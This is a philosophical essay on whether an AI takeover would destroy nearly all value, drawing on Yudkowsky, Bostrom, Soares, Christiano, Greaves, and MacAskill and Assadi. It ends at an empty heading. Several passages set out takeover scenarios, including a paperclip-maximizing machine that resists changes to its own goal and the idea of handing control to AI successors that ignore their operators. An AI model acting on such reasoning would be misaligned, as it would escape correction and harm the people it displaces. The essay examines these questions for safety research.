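Knowing where value comes from is not enough to decide whether the paintings in the art museum that the paperclip machines left standing still have value. A realist might say that the paintings are still good, or that all their value lay in people's experience of them. A constructivist could also give either answer, because it isn't obvious whether we value paintings for themselves or only for the experience of looking at them.

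## What "value" means in arguments about AI takeover

People who worry about a takeover by AI don't agree on whether value depends on anyone's attitudes, or on much else in moral philosophy. Many of them therefore use the word "value" as a placeholder for whatever the speaker wants, or should want, from the long-term future of intelligent life that began on Earth. A hedonist who says that a takeover would destroy value means that it would leave very little pleasure. Someone who cares most about friendship means something different by the same sentence.

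### A word left open

The usage belongs to discussions of value alignment, the problem of building an AI whose effects are good by its makers' standards. It has a practical purpose, which is to let people work together on shared problems while they still disagree about the goal. For example, one programmer might want to fill the future with happiness, and another might want whatever humanity would choose after long reflection. Both have to work out how to convey their goal to a machine, keep it stable when the machine rewrites its own code, and recover if they described it badly.

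The machine itself doesn't have to share the goal. Someone might build a cautious "genie" that has no general idea of what is good and carries out one instruction at a time, after checking that it has understood. If the results are good by its makers' standards, the makers have solved the alignment problem, even though nothing in the genie's utility function resembles value.

"Value" could mean several things. One is whatever a large majority of people would find desirable if they knew enough and had thought about it for long enough. Another is a list of things that people already want very much, such as truth, love, beauty and challenge, perhaps adapted for minds that can enjoy more than ours can. Newcomers to the subject often suggest something more immediate, like curing cancer or not turning the world into paperclips. People who think that all talk of right and wrong is confused tend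 to favor such immediate goals too, because they still don't want to be turned into paperclips. A few people identify value with a single simple thing. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber once suggested that the only proper goal for any agent was to get better at compressing the information from its senses.

Some views about what is valuable don't fit the placeholder. If every sufficiently intelligent being would come to pursue the same true good, nobody would need to align an advanced AI. And if what matters most is that AIs are free to follow their own desires, it may be wrong to try to choose those desires for them. So the placeholder isn't entirely neutral, because anyone who uses it assumes that an AI's goals could turn out badly and that it is acceptable for people to shape them.

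This ambiguity also makes people seem to agree more than they do. Two people can both say that a takeover would destroy almost all value, and discover only when they discuss Happy Successors that one meant happiness and the other meant human civilisation.

### Extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004), which proposes a goal for a very powerful AI, gives the best-known way to fill in the placeholder. It starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred asked for box A, but in another sense he wants box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this second sense his volition.

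It is harder to say what Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, would want an AI to do with the world. He would need years of education to form a view, and by then he might have rejected many of his current beliefs. But it is already clear that he wouldn't want anyone to cover the solar system in paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip is.

Extrapolating someone's volition also takes into account the kind of person they hope to be. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. If he had outgrown it, the plan would horrify him, so killing Steve isn't part of his volition.

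The proposal for humanity as a whole is to find out what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured together. The AI would act only where the resulting wishes agreed. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might block a weak, confused one held by 60%, so this isn't a majority vote.

Yudkowsky warns that a volition might be unpredictable ("spread"), contradict itself ("muddle"), or be so far from a person's present views that they couldn't understand it ("distance"). All three problems should make the AI more reluctant to act, especially in pursuit of a positive goal. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp. That is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but not to fill our lives with cheesecake now. If humanity's wishes are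 too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should shut down or call a programmer.

On this account, people can be badly wrong about value, because nobody has done the extrapolation. Like constructivism, it makes value depend on the standpoint of those who value things. But people's wishes might not converge. Yudkowsky expects that even Fred would have designed a different AI if his life had gone slightly differently. Once their wishes were extrapolated, people would probably agree in condemning Unfeeling Machines, but they might never agree about Happy Successors, and then there would be no answer to how much value that scenario contains.

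If the proposal starts with living humans, animals and future people affect the result only to the extent that those humans come to care about them. A value realist could accept the proposal as a way to find out what is good, or as a fair way to decide what a powerful machine should do, without accepting it as a definition of value.

### The argument for fragility

*Value is Fragile* defends a stronger claim, that almost nothing of worth would survive a break with human values. The essay relies on dozens of earlier ones and never sets its argument out in order, but it runs roughly like this:

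1. The human standard for a good future has many parts.
2. Some of those parts are so important that leaving out just one would make the future nearly worthless, even if all the others were kept.
3. A powerful machine's goals need not include all of them, and probably won't unless someone puts them there.
4. Nothing else would supply the missing parts once such a machine controlled the future.

The first premise is true as a description of what people care about. Hedonists can accept that description and deny that it is evidence about value, since people might care about many things even if only pleasure is good. Hedonists would still have to worry about a takeover, because a machine could be indifferent to pleasure as easily as to anything else, but they would think pleasure was the only valuable thing that could be lost.

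The second premise rests on examples. In one, a mind has every human value except boredom, and spends the rest of time repeating the best experience it has found. In another, a mind turns itself into something like Nozick's experience machine. It feels as if it is making discoveries and helping friends, but the discoveries and friends aren't real.

A hedonist will think that both of these futures are excellent. If 1,000 billion later lives were exact copies of one happy life at welfare 10, they would be worth 10,000 billion units on the total view, the same as Flourishing. Someone who values variety might still say that its absence makes the repetitive future somewhat worse but not worthless. How much worse depends on how the parts of value combine. If there are five parts, each worth 20 out of 100, and we add them up, losing one leaves 80. But if we multiply them, so that none counts without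 the others, losing one leaves nothing.

The argument depends on at least some parts of value combining in something like multiplication, so that losing one of them would leave no value at all. This is plausible for consciousness, since there can be no joy or grief without it. It is less plausible for boredom, and few people would say it of a sense of humour. The essay claims only that more than one kind of loss would have this effect.

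#### Small errors and extreme pursuit

The idea that a powerful machine would push its goals to an extreme also supports the argument. An architect told only to keep costs down will sacrifice all comfort to save a few more pounds. A machine with a slightly mistaken goal might likewise sacrifice everything the goal leaves out. Two goals that lead to the same actions in ordinary life can lead to very different universes when pursued to an extreme.

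Whether this happens depends on the goals. The goal of making at least one paperclip is very close to the goal of making as many as possible, but a machine with the first goal could stop after a minute and leave the stars alone. A machine that gave even a little weight to what others want might set aside a few galaxies for them, since doing so would barely limit what it could achieve. For someone whose main moral concern is to prevent suffering, value hardly seems fragile, because most arbitrary goals lead to universes full of things that don't suffer, such as paperclips or rocks.

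The paperclip example may also make fragility look more obvious than it is, since paperclips are nothing like what people care about. It is less clear what would happen if a machine trained to be honest and helpful ended up with a slightly odd idea of honesty. Average and total utilitarians, or people who disagree about whether pleasure or satisfied desire makes a life go well, can cooperate for years before their theories imply different actions. Nobody has a good account of how hard a machine would have to pursue its goal before a small error in that goal became a disaster.

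A varied universe can still lack value. Some critics think that the danger comes from giving one machine control of everything, and that several competing machines would produce a more varied world. Several machines probably would, but if one made paperclips, another made staples and a third calculated pi, the universe would contain nothing that most people would want. The digits of pi never settle into a repeating pattern, but few people would find an endless list of them interesting.

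If the argument works, it also applies to futures that humans control. The research organisation Forethought asks whether a nearly ideal future is a narrow target or a big one that society could reach without aiming for it, which it calls the "easy eutopia" view. Anyone who thinks that losing a single value could ruin the future should probably reject that view, and should then ask whether humans would hit the narrow target even if they stayed in control. Human moralities differ, and one reader of *Value is Fragile* objected that a future based on a weighted sum of them all might still horrify many of us.

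#### Could the missing values be recovered?

The third premise allows that a machine might arrive at our values by itself. *Value is Fragile* argues that an efficient machine would not develop human boredom. It would explore only while it was likely to find something better, and then repeat the best thing it had found. Some boredom might seem useful to any intelligent being, since a mind that never tries anything new will miss better options, but the human wish for constant novelty, even when it serves no further purpose, is a peculiarity of how we evolved.

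Another critic compared human values to the formula of about 8,000 parts that the chess computer Deep Blue used to evaluate positions. If someone deleted the formula, engineers could construct another from the aim of winning at chess. Perhaps our values are also just means to a simpler end, and a successor could reconstruct whatever was useful in them. A defender of fragility can answer that the critic treats as instrumental what the rest of us regard as having final value. Evolution's "end" was reproduction, but most people don't care about reproduction above everything else. If Deep Blue had loved its formula for its own sake, a new program that won more games without it would not have preserved what Deep Blue loved.

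In a discussion of the essay, Yudkowsky gave a medium probability that a machine built by careless programmers would have something like pleasure and pain, but a low probability that it would share our taste for novelty or have a sense of humour. The difference affects what would be lost, because a universe that contained pleasure would still have some value, even without humour.

### Can a brilliant machine want only paperclips?

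Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A superintelligent machine might want only to count the grains of sand on a particular island. This claim, which he calls the orthogonality thesis, is a reply to a natural objection to the third premise, that a machine clever enough to take over the world would be too clever to spend it on paperclips. The thesis has small exceptions, since a very simple mind couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent.

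Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, and the orthogonality thesis depends heavily on this definition. Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he doesn't care at all about pains on Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this was irrational. But the man could be extremely good at arranging his diary to get what he wants, and the orthogonality thesis requires only this kind of skill of a machine.

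David Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire gives the thesis some support. If he was right, a machine could learn every moral truth and carry on making paperclips. Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume, though. Even if some beliefs can motivate people by themselves, a strong enough desire for paperclips might outweigh them. And even if everyone who fully understands morality is moved by it, a machine might be a superb planner but lack whatever capacity full moral understanding requires.

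A moral realist can accept that all of this is possible and still doubt that it will happen. Perhaps any mind that understood people well enough to defeat them would in practice also come to see why their suffering matters. The definition of intelligence doesn't rule this out, and the Alignment Forum entry on the paperclip maximizer concedes in a footnote that an empirical form of moral realism like this might be true. Some evidence against it is that people who understand others very well sometimes use that understanding to hurt them.

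We also couldn't count on the machine to correct its own goal. If it came to want something other than paperclips, the universe would end up with fewer of them, so its current goal gives it a reason not to change. Bostrom lists some exceptions. A machine might adopt a final goal of keeping its promises so that others would deal with it, or it might already want to become more compassionate. But a machine that adopts a goal to win trust will adopt one that its partners can check, which needn't be a good one, and a machine that wants to become more compassionate already has one of the values in question.

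Another objection is that people don't divide neatly into a part that reasons and a part that wants. For example, someone who keeps putting off work they sincerely want to finish doesn't have a goal in the way the imaginary paperclip machine does. This may well be true of humans, and perhaps of many AIs, but the thesis is about which minds could exist.

For the same reason, the thesis can't support the fragility argument by itself. The third premise is that a machine's goals probably won't include all of our values, and orthogonality shows only that they might not. Bostrom adds that simple goals would be easier to build into a machine than human ones. Today's AI systems learn from huge amounts of human writing, so their goals are unlikely to be a random selection from all possible goals. But they could learn a great deal about what people value without coming to value it. The Alignment Forum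 entry reports that Yudkowsky meant the paperclip story to show how training might leave a machine with a goal that nobody chose and that looks arbitrary to us. He didn't intend it to be about a factory owner's careless order.

### Grading the outcomes

In 2022 the AI researcher Nate Soares, with Rob Bensinger, sorted possible futures into seven grades and estimated how likely each was under various conditions. The last column below gives his odds, converted to percentages, for a world in which humans never develop superintelligent AI or greatly enhance their own minds, and no aliens interfere.

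| Grade | What it means | Soares's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value is realised | 14% |
| Weak Utopia | Worse than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with splendid human civilisations | 68% |
| Pretty Good | Worse again, but at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 3% |
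| Conscious Meh | Worse again, but no worse than an empty universe, with plenty of conscious experience | 7% |
| Unconscious Meh | The same, with little or no conscious experience | 7% |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1% |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | about 0% |

Soares called his numbers rough and unstable, and they reflect only his views at the time. He thought some kind of utopia was almost certain if people managed to direct superintelligent AI at what they would ideally want. If they built it without solving that problem, he expected it to kill everyone and fill the universe with something like paperclips. On this scale, Unfeeling Machines is an Unconscious Meh and Lasting Misery is a Weak Dystopia. Happy Successors could be anything from a Conscious Meh upwards, depending on what the successors are like and who is grading.

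One reader started to fill in their own estimates but gave up because they couldn't tell whether "value" was defined by their own values or by an average of what all humans would want on reflection. A respondent told them to use their own idea of what is good. The respondent thought that extrapolated volition, meaning what people would want on reflection, was a useful rough way to refer to the good, and that all humans should count equally in it. The respondent added that extrapolating from their own mind alone would probably give the same result, partly because they would want to take everyone else's wishes into account.

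The reader's complaint was fair. An estimate of the probability of Weak Utopia combines a prediction about what will happen with a judgement about how good it would be. Two people who give different percentages may expect the same future but rate it differently. This problem would eventually disappear if everyone's reflective values converged, but nobody knows whether they do.

Soares favours what he calls cosmopolitan value, which includes concern for every being that can feel, however strange. He says he isn't judging the future by how much it benefits humans. Critics ask how a preference for human values over other values can be cosmopolitan. He replies that concern for strangers is a human value, and that being cosmopolitan doesn't mean averaging the preferences of everything that has them. In his view, a cosmopolitan should be happier to see a galaxy go to friendly and curious beings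 than to a paperclip machine, even though the machine would prefer the opposite.

### Successors who can feel

An AI takeover wouldn't necessarily mean the loss of almost all value. Careful versions of the case for worrying about AI contain separate arguments that AI systems might permanently deprive humanity of power and that this would be an existential catastrophe. The second claim is easy to defend in Unfeeling Machines, but much harder in Happy Successors.

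Bostrom has compared a technologically advanced society with no one conscious in it to a Disneyland without children. To show that this is possible, Soares imagines a time machine that performs random actions, then resets time and tries again unless the universe ends up full of paperclips. From the outside, the machine would seem to plan ingeniously and defend itself against every attack, because only the histories in which it succeeded would remain. Yet it would never think or feel anything. No one could build this machine, but it suggests that the power to steer the future doesn't logically require consciousness.

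Soares was also 90% confident that, out of hundreds of superintelligent AIs of unrelated designs, fewer than 1% would be conscious. Even if all of them were conscious in the remaining 10% of cases, the chance for any one of them would be at most about 11%. He based his estimate on his own incomplete theory of how consciousness evolved in humans, which he didn't set out. Someone who thinks consciousness tends to come with intelligence would give a much higher figure.

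*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that many people who expect a takeover to leave little of value may be picturing the paperclip maximizer, and cites a Twitter poll as evidence that this stereotype is influential. The expected value might be quite different if the AIs were conscious. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the beings who replace us are conscious, and that if they are, there will be 1,000 billion of them at welfare 10. Their expected total welfare is 7,000 billion, compared with 10,000 billion in Flourishing, which is a large loss but far from a total one. If they were capable of richer experiences than we are and had welfare 15, the expected total would be 10,500 billion, and a total utilitarian should slightly prefer the takeover.

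These calculations assume that the AIs in charge would create many beings like themselves, but those AIs might not. A conscious AI could turn the galaxies into paperclips and enjoy them without creating any other conscious beings. An AI without feelings could also create many good lives, as in Greaves's example.

#### When to hand over the universe

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who describes a common feeling that "we should be happy for our AI descendants, whatever they choose to do". People who feel this way usually accept that a universe of paperclips would be bad, but can't believe that a real AI would want anything so dull. Christiano disagrees. He thinks they are comparing AIs to children, when they could just as well compare them to corporations. A company that spread through space and maximised its profits for ever would be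 a poor successor to humanity.

He allows that an AI could have moral value without being obedient, and asks which AIs would be good successors, meaning ones it would be reasonable to hand the universe over to. One candidate he discusses is an AI that evolved in a simulated world under conditions somewhat like ours. If its civilisation would have handed over power to others in a similar position, we might have reason to do the same for it, as a kind of bargain among civilisations that can never meet.

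A critic objected that anyone willing to hand the universe over to such an AI must hope that it shares our values, and that an AI that shares our values is aligned. But Christiano uses "aligned" in a narrow sense, for an AI that is trying to do what its operator wants. An AI could ignore all its operators' wishes and still care about things worth caring about. The critic is right that we would judge those things by our own standards, because we have no others.

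#### Would happy strangers be enough?

Some people would regard even Happy Successors as a disaster. A few value other beings' experiences only as far as they resemble human ones, and expect competition to make our successors less and less like us. On that view, the successors' 10s may count for very little. Others accept that the successors' happiness is good but think that much else would be missing. Yudkowsky and Soares took this position in 2025 about their example of galaxies full of tiny contented brains.

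The 2025 and 2026 literature on existential risk mostly treats a takeover as close to a total loss. MacAskill describes the usual approach to improving the future as avoiding "roughly zero-value" outcomes, and he counts both human extinction and misaligned takeover among them. The takeover that MacAskill and Assadi described in 2026 is a catastrophe partly because they stipulate that the future has almost no value, and a takeover by happy and curious beings might not meet that condition. Grouping takeover with extinction makes sense as a forecast that takeovers will resemble Unfeeling Machines. Anyone who extends the grouping to every possible takeover would need to explain why 1,000 billion good lives are worth roughly nothing.

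Defenders of AI successors can admit that a takeover would be terrible for the people it killed and for anyone who wants our species to survive. Their claim is about how much value the long-term future would contain, and it doesn't justify killing people to bring that future about.

### When values change slowly

Values can also change without a takeover. In 2010, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubted that human value was particularly fragile, since it has taken many forms and will keep changing with technology. Robin Hanson thought it acceptable, "if not ideal", for our descendants' values to depart from ours, as ours have departed from our ancestors'. He thought that attempting a world government to stop this would be riskier than letting it happen.

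Vladimir Nesov called this attitude "value deathism". People who believe they can't avoid death often persuade themselves that death is good, and he thought Goertzel and Hanson were doing the same with the loss of our values. In his view, it doesn't matter whether the change is sudden or gradual, because either way the people or machines in charge at the end won't be trying to bring about what we care about. If each generation kept 99% of its parents' values and lost the rest for good, about 37% of the original values would be left after 100 generations and almost none after 1,000, although no generation would have noticed a catastrophe.

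The charge is a little unfair to Hanson, who said the change wasn't ideal and objected mainly to what it would take to prevent it. But Nesov is right that whether something is bad doesn't depend on whether we can prevent it.

One of the better replies to Nesov was that the future isn't ours to lose, because a growing number of others will share it and have as much claim to shape it as we do. Nesov answered that he was talking about what we prefer, not about our rights. Another critic pointed out that our ancestors condemned lending money at interest, and would probably have changed their minds if they had seen how useful loans are in a modern economy. They would have kept their underlying value and learned that it didn't require condemning interest.

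Many people also want later generations to think for themselves and to decide based on what they know of the world by then. They would be disappointed if their own opinions still governed everything in a thousand years. Even Nesov didn't want to freeze today's opinions. He wanted change to come from reflection, not from accident or from whatever reproduces fastest. Bostrom suggests that people may be relaxed about changes in their final goals because they don't know exactly what those goals are. That uncertainty is a reason to let the goals change as we learn more.

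Extrapolated volition offers a test of whether a change in values is a correction or a loss. The change is a correction if we would endorse it once we understood the reasons for it, and a loss if we would regret it however well anyone explained it. The test is hard to apply to changes over thousands of years, because a future person might find their own values obvious but be unable to make us understand them. It also assumes that what we would want on reflection is the right standard, but contented slaveholders might regret abolition however long they reflected.

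Happy Successors could also come about gradually. Suppose that over 100,000 years our descendants replace their bodies and then their interests, little by little and always by choice, until nothing human remains. The later lives could be identical to those after a violent takeover, with 1,000 billion beings at welfare 10. Someone who accepts the slow version but is appalled by the violent one must object to more than the kind of beings who live at the end. They may care about the people the takeover kills, or about whether humanity chose its successors. Nesov would say that if those beings have lost what we care about, the slow version is just as great a loss, and we are only more used to it.

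## How much value a catastrophe must destroy

The claim that an AI takeover would be close to a total loss is about how much value would be lost. Bostrom's and Ord's definitions can't be used to check it because neither sets a threshold. Greaves compares several ways to be more precise.

### From extinction to lost value

She starts with extinction, or more exactly "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". If Earth became uninhabitable but people lived just as well on other planets, no such extinction would have occurred, since it doesn't matter morally where people live.

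Some catastrophes might be nearly as bad as extinction even if humanity survives them. A nuclear war could leave the survivors at subsistence level permanently. Extreme climate change could permanently lower the number of people Earth can support without hastening extinction. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime that uses mass surveillance to stay in power for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. If only extinction counts as an existential catastrophe, the eruption is the catastrophe, even though the regime did most of the damage when it took over.

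Greaves therefore defines an existential catastrophe as an event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. This definition picks out terrible events only if extinction would be terrible, which she assumes for simplicity. Someone who thinks other animals would be better off without us would need a different benchmark, perhaps one that counts only the value of human lives.

### Setting the zero

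Suppose we define an existential catastrophe as one that destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. As with utility, that fraction is undefined until we choose a zero. Greaves avoids this problem by defining the value of humanity's future as the amount that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. The fraction lost is then a ratio of two differences in value, so it is the same whatever zero and unit we use.

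The table shows the fraction of value lost by getting each future instead of Flourishing, on the three population axiologies discussed earlier. It covers some of the five futures, plus the mediocre future in which 1,000 billion later people have lives at 3.

| Future | Total view | Average view | Critical level of 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mediocre lives | 70% | 140% | 117% |
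| Lasting Misery | 150% | 300% | 250% |
| Happy Successors | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the total view, if the later lives are mediocre, their value falls from 10,000 billion to 3,000 billion, a loss of 70%. On the average view, mediocre lives lower average welfare from about 9.5 to 3.2, while extinction would lower it only to 5, so the loss is 140% of the loss from extinction.

Greaves thinks either 50% or 90% would be a reasonable threshold for "a large fraction", and she is happy to leave this vague because the ordinary concept is vague too. But the mediocre future is an existential catastrophe on the total view only if the threshold is 50%, while on the average and critical-level views it is one at either threshold.

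Her zero is the world as it would be if humans vanished painlessly tomorrow. Animals would go on living, and their lives would be good or bad to some extent. She also leaves out any value that has nothing to do with us, such as the pleasures of aliens we never meet. An event could therefore destroy 100% of the value of humanity's future without destroying all value, even on Earth.

### From actual losses to expected ones

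If an existential catastrophe has to destroy actual value, nobody can be sure that one has happened until long afterwards, because a dictatorship that looks permanent might collapse in twenty years. On this definition, a harmless act would also count as an existential catastrophe if it happened to turn out badly enough. For example, helping someone across the road slightly changes which people meet and have children, and so who is born later, and one of those people might go on to found a permanent dictatorship.

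Greaves finds this a little strange but not clearly wrong, since it doesn't follow that we should spend anything on stopping people from crossing roads. We could avoid the strangeness by counting only harm that is part of the event itself, as the deaths in the 2004 Boxing Day tsunami were. But then even human extinction might not count, because it is so bad mostly due to the loss of the future that would have followed.

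She prefers to define existential catastrophe in terms of expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

EV − EV<sub>C</sub> > α (EV − EV<sub>X</sub>)

Here EV is the expected value of the future as things stand, EV<sub>C</sub> is its expected value if C happens, and EV<sub>X</sub> is its expected value if humanity goes extinct immediately but painlessly. The threshold α is a large fraction, such as 0.9. C must lower the expected value by more than that fraction of the amount that immediate, painless extinction would lower it.

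#### A narrow escape hatch

Greaves imagines a worldwide dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out, although there is about a 1% chance that people will overthrow it. Let Flourishing be worth 100, a lasting dictatorship 1 and extinction 0, and suppose Flourishing was certain before the takeover. The expected value afterwards is

0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99

The takeover reduces expected value by about 98, and painless extinction would have reduced it by 100. So the takeover passes the test even with a threshold of 90%.

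The best future still possible is worth 100, just as it was before the takeover. If humanity's "potential" means the value of the best possible future, the takeover has destroyed none of it. Even extinction might not destroy any, because a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle bring everyone back. We could try to exclude such far-fetched possibilities, but they are far-fetched because they are improbable, and taking probability into account leads back to expected value.

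Ord considers another definition in a note, on which potential is the expected value of the future if humanity does the best it can. Greaves objects that many catastrophes are bad because people won't do the best they can afterwards. By assuming that they will, the definition excludes permanent dictatorships, which it should cover. She concludes that potential, properly understood, is equivalent to expected value, and that talking about expected value directly would be less confusing.

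This translation may leave out what humanity was capable of. Suppose everyone had been 99% sure that the takeover was coming. Expected value would already have been only about 3, and the takeover would have reduced it by about a third, so it wouldn't be an existential catastrophe by either of Greaves's thresholds. She accepts that an event can fail the test because it was nearly certain, and this makes sense if the aim is to decide what is still worth preventing. But people living under the regime could reasonably say that humanity had been capable of something far better, even though everyone had seen the takeover coming.

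#### Catastrophes that reverse

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. They also use the example of a regime from which humanity has a slight chance of escaping, and if that chance later disappears, they count a second existential catastrophe. With the numbers above, this second event lowers expected value from 1.99 to 1, a loss of just under half, so whether it counts depends on how large a fraction the definition requires. If life under the regime were worth nothing, the second event would destroy all the remaining expected value.

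If people escape, expected value rises from about 2 to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. They suggest that the origin of life may have been another example. With this term, we can say that the takeover was worth almost any sacrifice to prevent, even though everything turned out well.

"Existential Risk and Existential Hope: Definitions" uses "value" to mean "whatever it is we care about and want in the world", whereas Greaves is mostly concerned with how good the future is from an impartial point of view. The two senses could differ in Happy Successors if we want human civilisation to continue.

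### Causing a loss and learning of one

To apply the test, we need the expected value of the future "if C happens", which we can work out in two ways. Greaves distinguishes them with a case called Secret lock-in. A dictatorship has taken over the world, but people reasonably hope that a resistance movement will win. Only the inner circle knows that powerful AI has made the regime permanent.

Suppose that, on the public's evidence, there is an 80% chance that the resistance will win, making the future worth 100, and a 20% chance that the regime will last, making it worth 1. The future's expected value is then 80.2. Now suppose someone leaks proof that the regime is permanent. If we update the probabilities on this proof, which philosophers call conditioning, the expected value falls to 1. That is a drop of almost 99%, so the leak itself counts as an existential catastrophe.

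Greaves would rather say that the catastrophe happened when the dictatorship took over, and that people learned of it from the leak. She therefore replaces conditioning with counterfactual imaging, which judges an event by what it would cause. Finding proof that a regime is permanent doesn't make it permanent. So we keep the probabilities at 80% and 20%, and suppose that people find the same "proof" in either case, although it would be misleading if the resistance could still win. Expected value stays at 80.2, and the leak isn't a catastrophe. The leak could be a catastrophe if it caused a resistance that could have won to give up.

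Looking at how people's expectations change over time wouldn't avoid the problem, because human extinction would leave nobody to become more pessimistic.

Imaging has a problem with events that everyone already knows about. If a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and was public knowledge, then in 2023 our evidence would already include it. Supposing that it happened would change nothing, so the test seems to imply that the dictatorship wasn't a catastrophe. Greaves suggests judging such an event by the evidence people had before it happened.

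Alternatively, we could use objective chances, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord intended. John F. Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, and he may have been estimating something real about the political situation, not just expressing his own uncertainty. But the chance of a war might differ between a psychologist's description of the world and an economist's, and it isn't obvious which to use. For this reason, Greaves prefers probabilities based on evidence, although she thinks either approach is reasonable.

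### Losses that go below zero

A loss can exceed 100% because some futures are worse than extinction. If Flourishing is worth 100 and extinction 0, Lasting Misery is worth −50 on the total view, so falling from Flourishing to Lasting Misery is a loss of 150. Describing this as "losing all value" would count only 100 of that 150.

The test fails if the future is already expected to be worse than extinction. Suppose the future's expected value is −20, extinction's value is 0, and α is 0.9. Extinction would be an improvement of 20, or a "fall" of −20, so the threshold is nine-tenths of that, −18. An event that changes nothing causes a fall of 0, which is above the threshold, so it counts as an existential catastrophe. Extinction doesn't count, because −20 is below the threshold. Greaves therefore has to assume that extinction would be bad.

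Her case of Short-lived astronomical suffering raises a different problem. In this century, a powerful sadist creates more people than would be expected to live from 2200 onwards, all of whom are tortured throughout their lives. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 everything returns to normal. In the five futures, if we put 2,000 billion people at −5 before the 1,000 billion people of Flourishing, the total for later lives would be 0, as in Extinction.

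If expected value is the only test, the sadist has caused an existential catastrophe. Greaves is inclined to exclude the case by requiring the loss to be permanent, as her preferred definition does. Her practical reason is that the definition should draw attention to the disasters people actually worry about, which make the whole future worse.

Even "permanent" could mean two things here. The loss is permanent in the sense that the future starting from the 2020s will always include the sadist's victims. But someone in 2300 who considers only what lies ahead will find nothing missing, and the case is excluded because the loss isn't permanent in this second sense. Excluding the case doesn't make it any less bad, and someone who adds up welfare should give preventing the sadist's plan the same priority as preventing extinction.

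### Do futures divide sharply in two?

A threshold for existential catastrophe is most useful if few likely futures fall close to it. Bostrom proposed that people who want to do good impartially should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any future without an existential catastrophe. He called this rule maxipok. He added that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. If their value varies continuously, a rule that treats every future above the threshold as equally OK will ignore large differences between them.

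In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013), Beckstead objected that reducing existential risk is only one of many ways to affect humanity's long-term potential. MacAskill and Assadi develop this objection in *Beyond Existential Risk* (January 2026). Dichotomy is their name for the claim that futures cluster around two values, one close to zero and the other very high, and that nothing we do can put us in between.

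#### Existential and trajectory impact

They divide the effect of an action into two parts. Let P<sub>b</sub> be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe if we do nothing special, and K<sub>b</sub> the expected value of the future if we avoid one. P<sub>x</sub> and K<sub>x</sub> are the corresponding figures if we take action x. If a catastrophe leaves the future worth nothing, the action changes expected value by

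(P<sub>x</sub> − P<sub>b</sub>) K<sub>b</sub> + P<sub>x</sub> (K<sub>x</sub> − K<sub>b</sub>)

The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from making a catastrophe more or less likely. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if there is no catastrophe.

In their main example, small terrorist groups will be able to kill everyone with advanced bioweapons, and governments are considering a strong world government to stop them. It would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also entrench more authoritarian control and reduce moral and cultural diversity, making the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasts. If survival without the world government is worth 100, the figures are:

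| | Chance of survival | Value if we survive | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No world government | 99% | 100 | 99 |
| World government | 100% | 95 | 95 |

The existential impact of creating the government is 0.01 × 100 = +1, and its trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5, so overall it makes things worse by 4. Under maxipok, creating it is still the right choice because it removes the risk of extinction. The government would be worth having only if it removed a risk greater than 5%.

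Forming the government destroys only about 4% of expected value, so it falls far short of an existential catastrophe by Greaves's test. That is a good reason not to call it one, but it doesn't justify ignoring the loss. Defenders of maxipok need to show that such choices hardly ever arise, which would follow from Dichotomy. MacAskill and Assadi consider three arguments for Dichotomy.

#### Will civilisations converge?

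Bostrom has suggested that many civilisations that are good enough would eventually approach the best possible course. If so, a civilisation that could achieve even 1% of what is possible might end up achieving 90%.

MacAskill and Assadi reply with the example of an immortal dictator who controls everything. The future could be anything from wonderful to horrific, depending on what the dictator wanted. The dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded by them.

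A better argument for convergence is that most people want only so much for themselves, but someone who wants to do good can always do more. If future people are extremely rich, even a weak preference for doing good might therefore determine how they use nearly all of their resources. But some selfish desires have no natural limit either. A person might want to collect galaxies, or to live for as long as physically possible. And people who sincerely try to do good might be mistaken about what is good, for example because they follow a false religion.

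One reader of *Against Maxipok*, an Effective Altruism Forum summary of the paper, thought this last problem might solve itself. People who want to do whatever is right, and not just to help chickens or build temples, have a reason to share evidence about what that is, so they might come to hold similar beliefs and create similar futures. Those futures wouldn't necessarily be good, though, because everyone might be wrong about what is right in the same way.

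#### Is there a limit to how good things can get?

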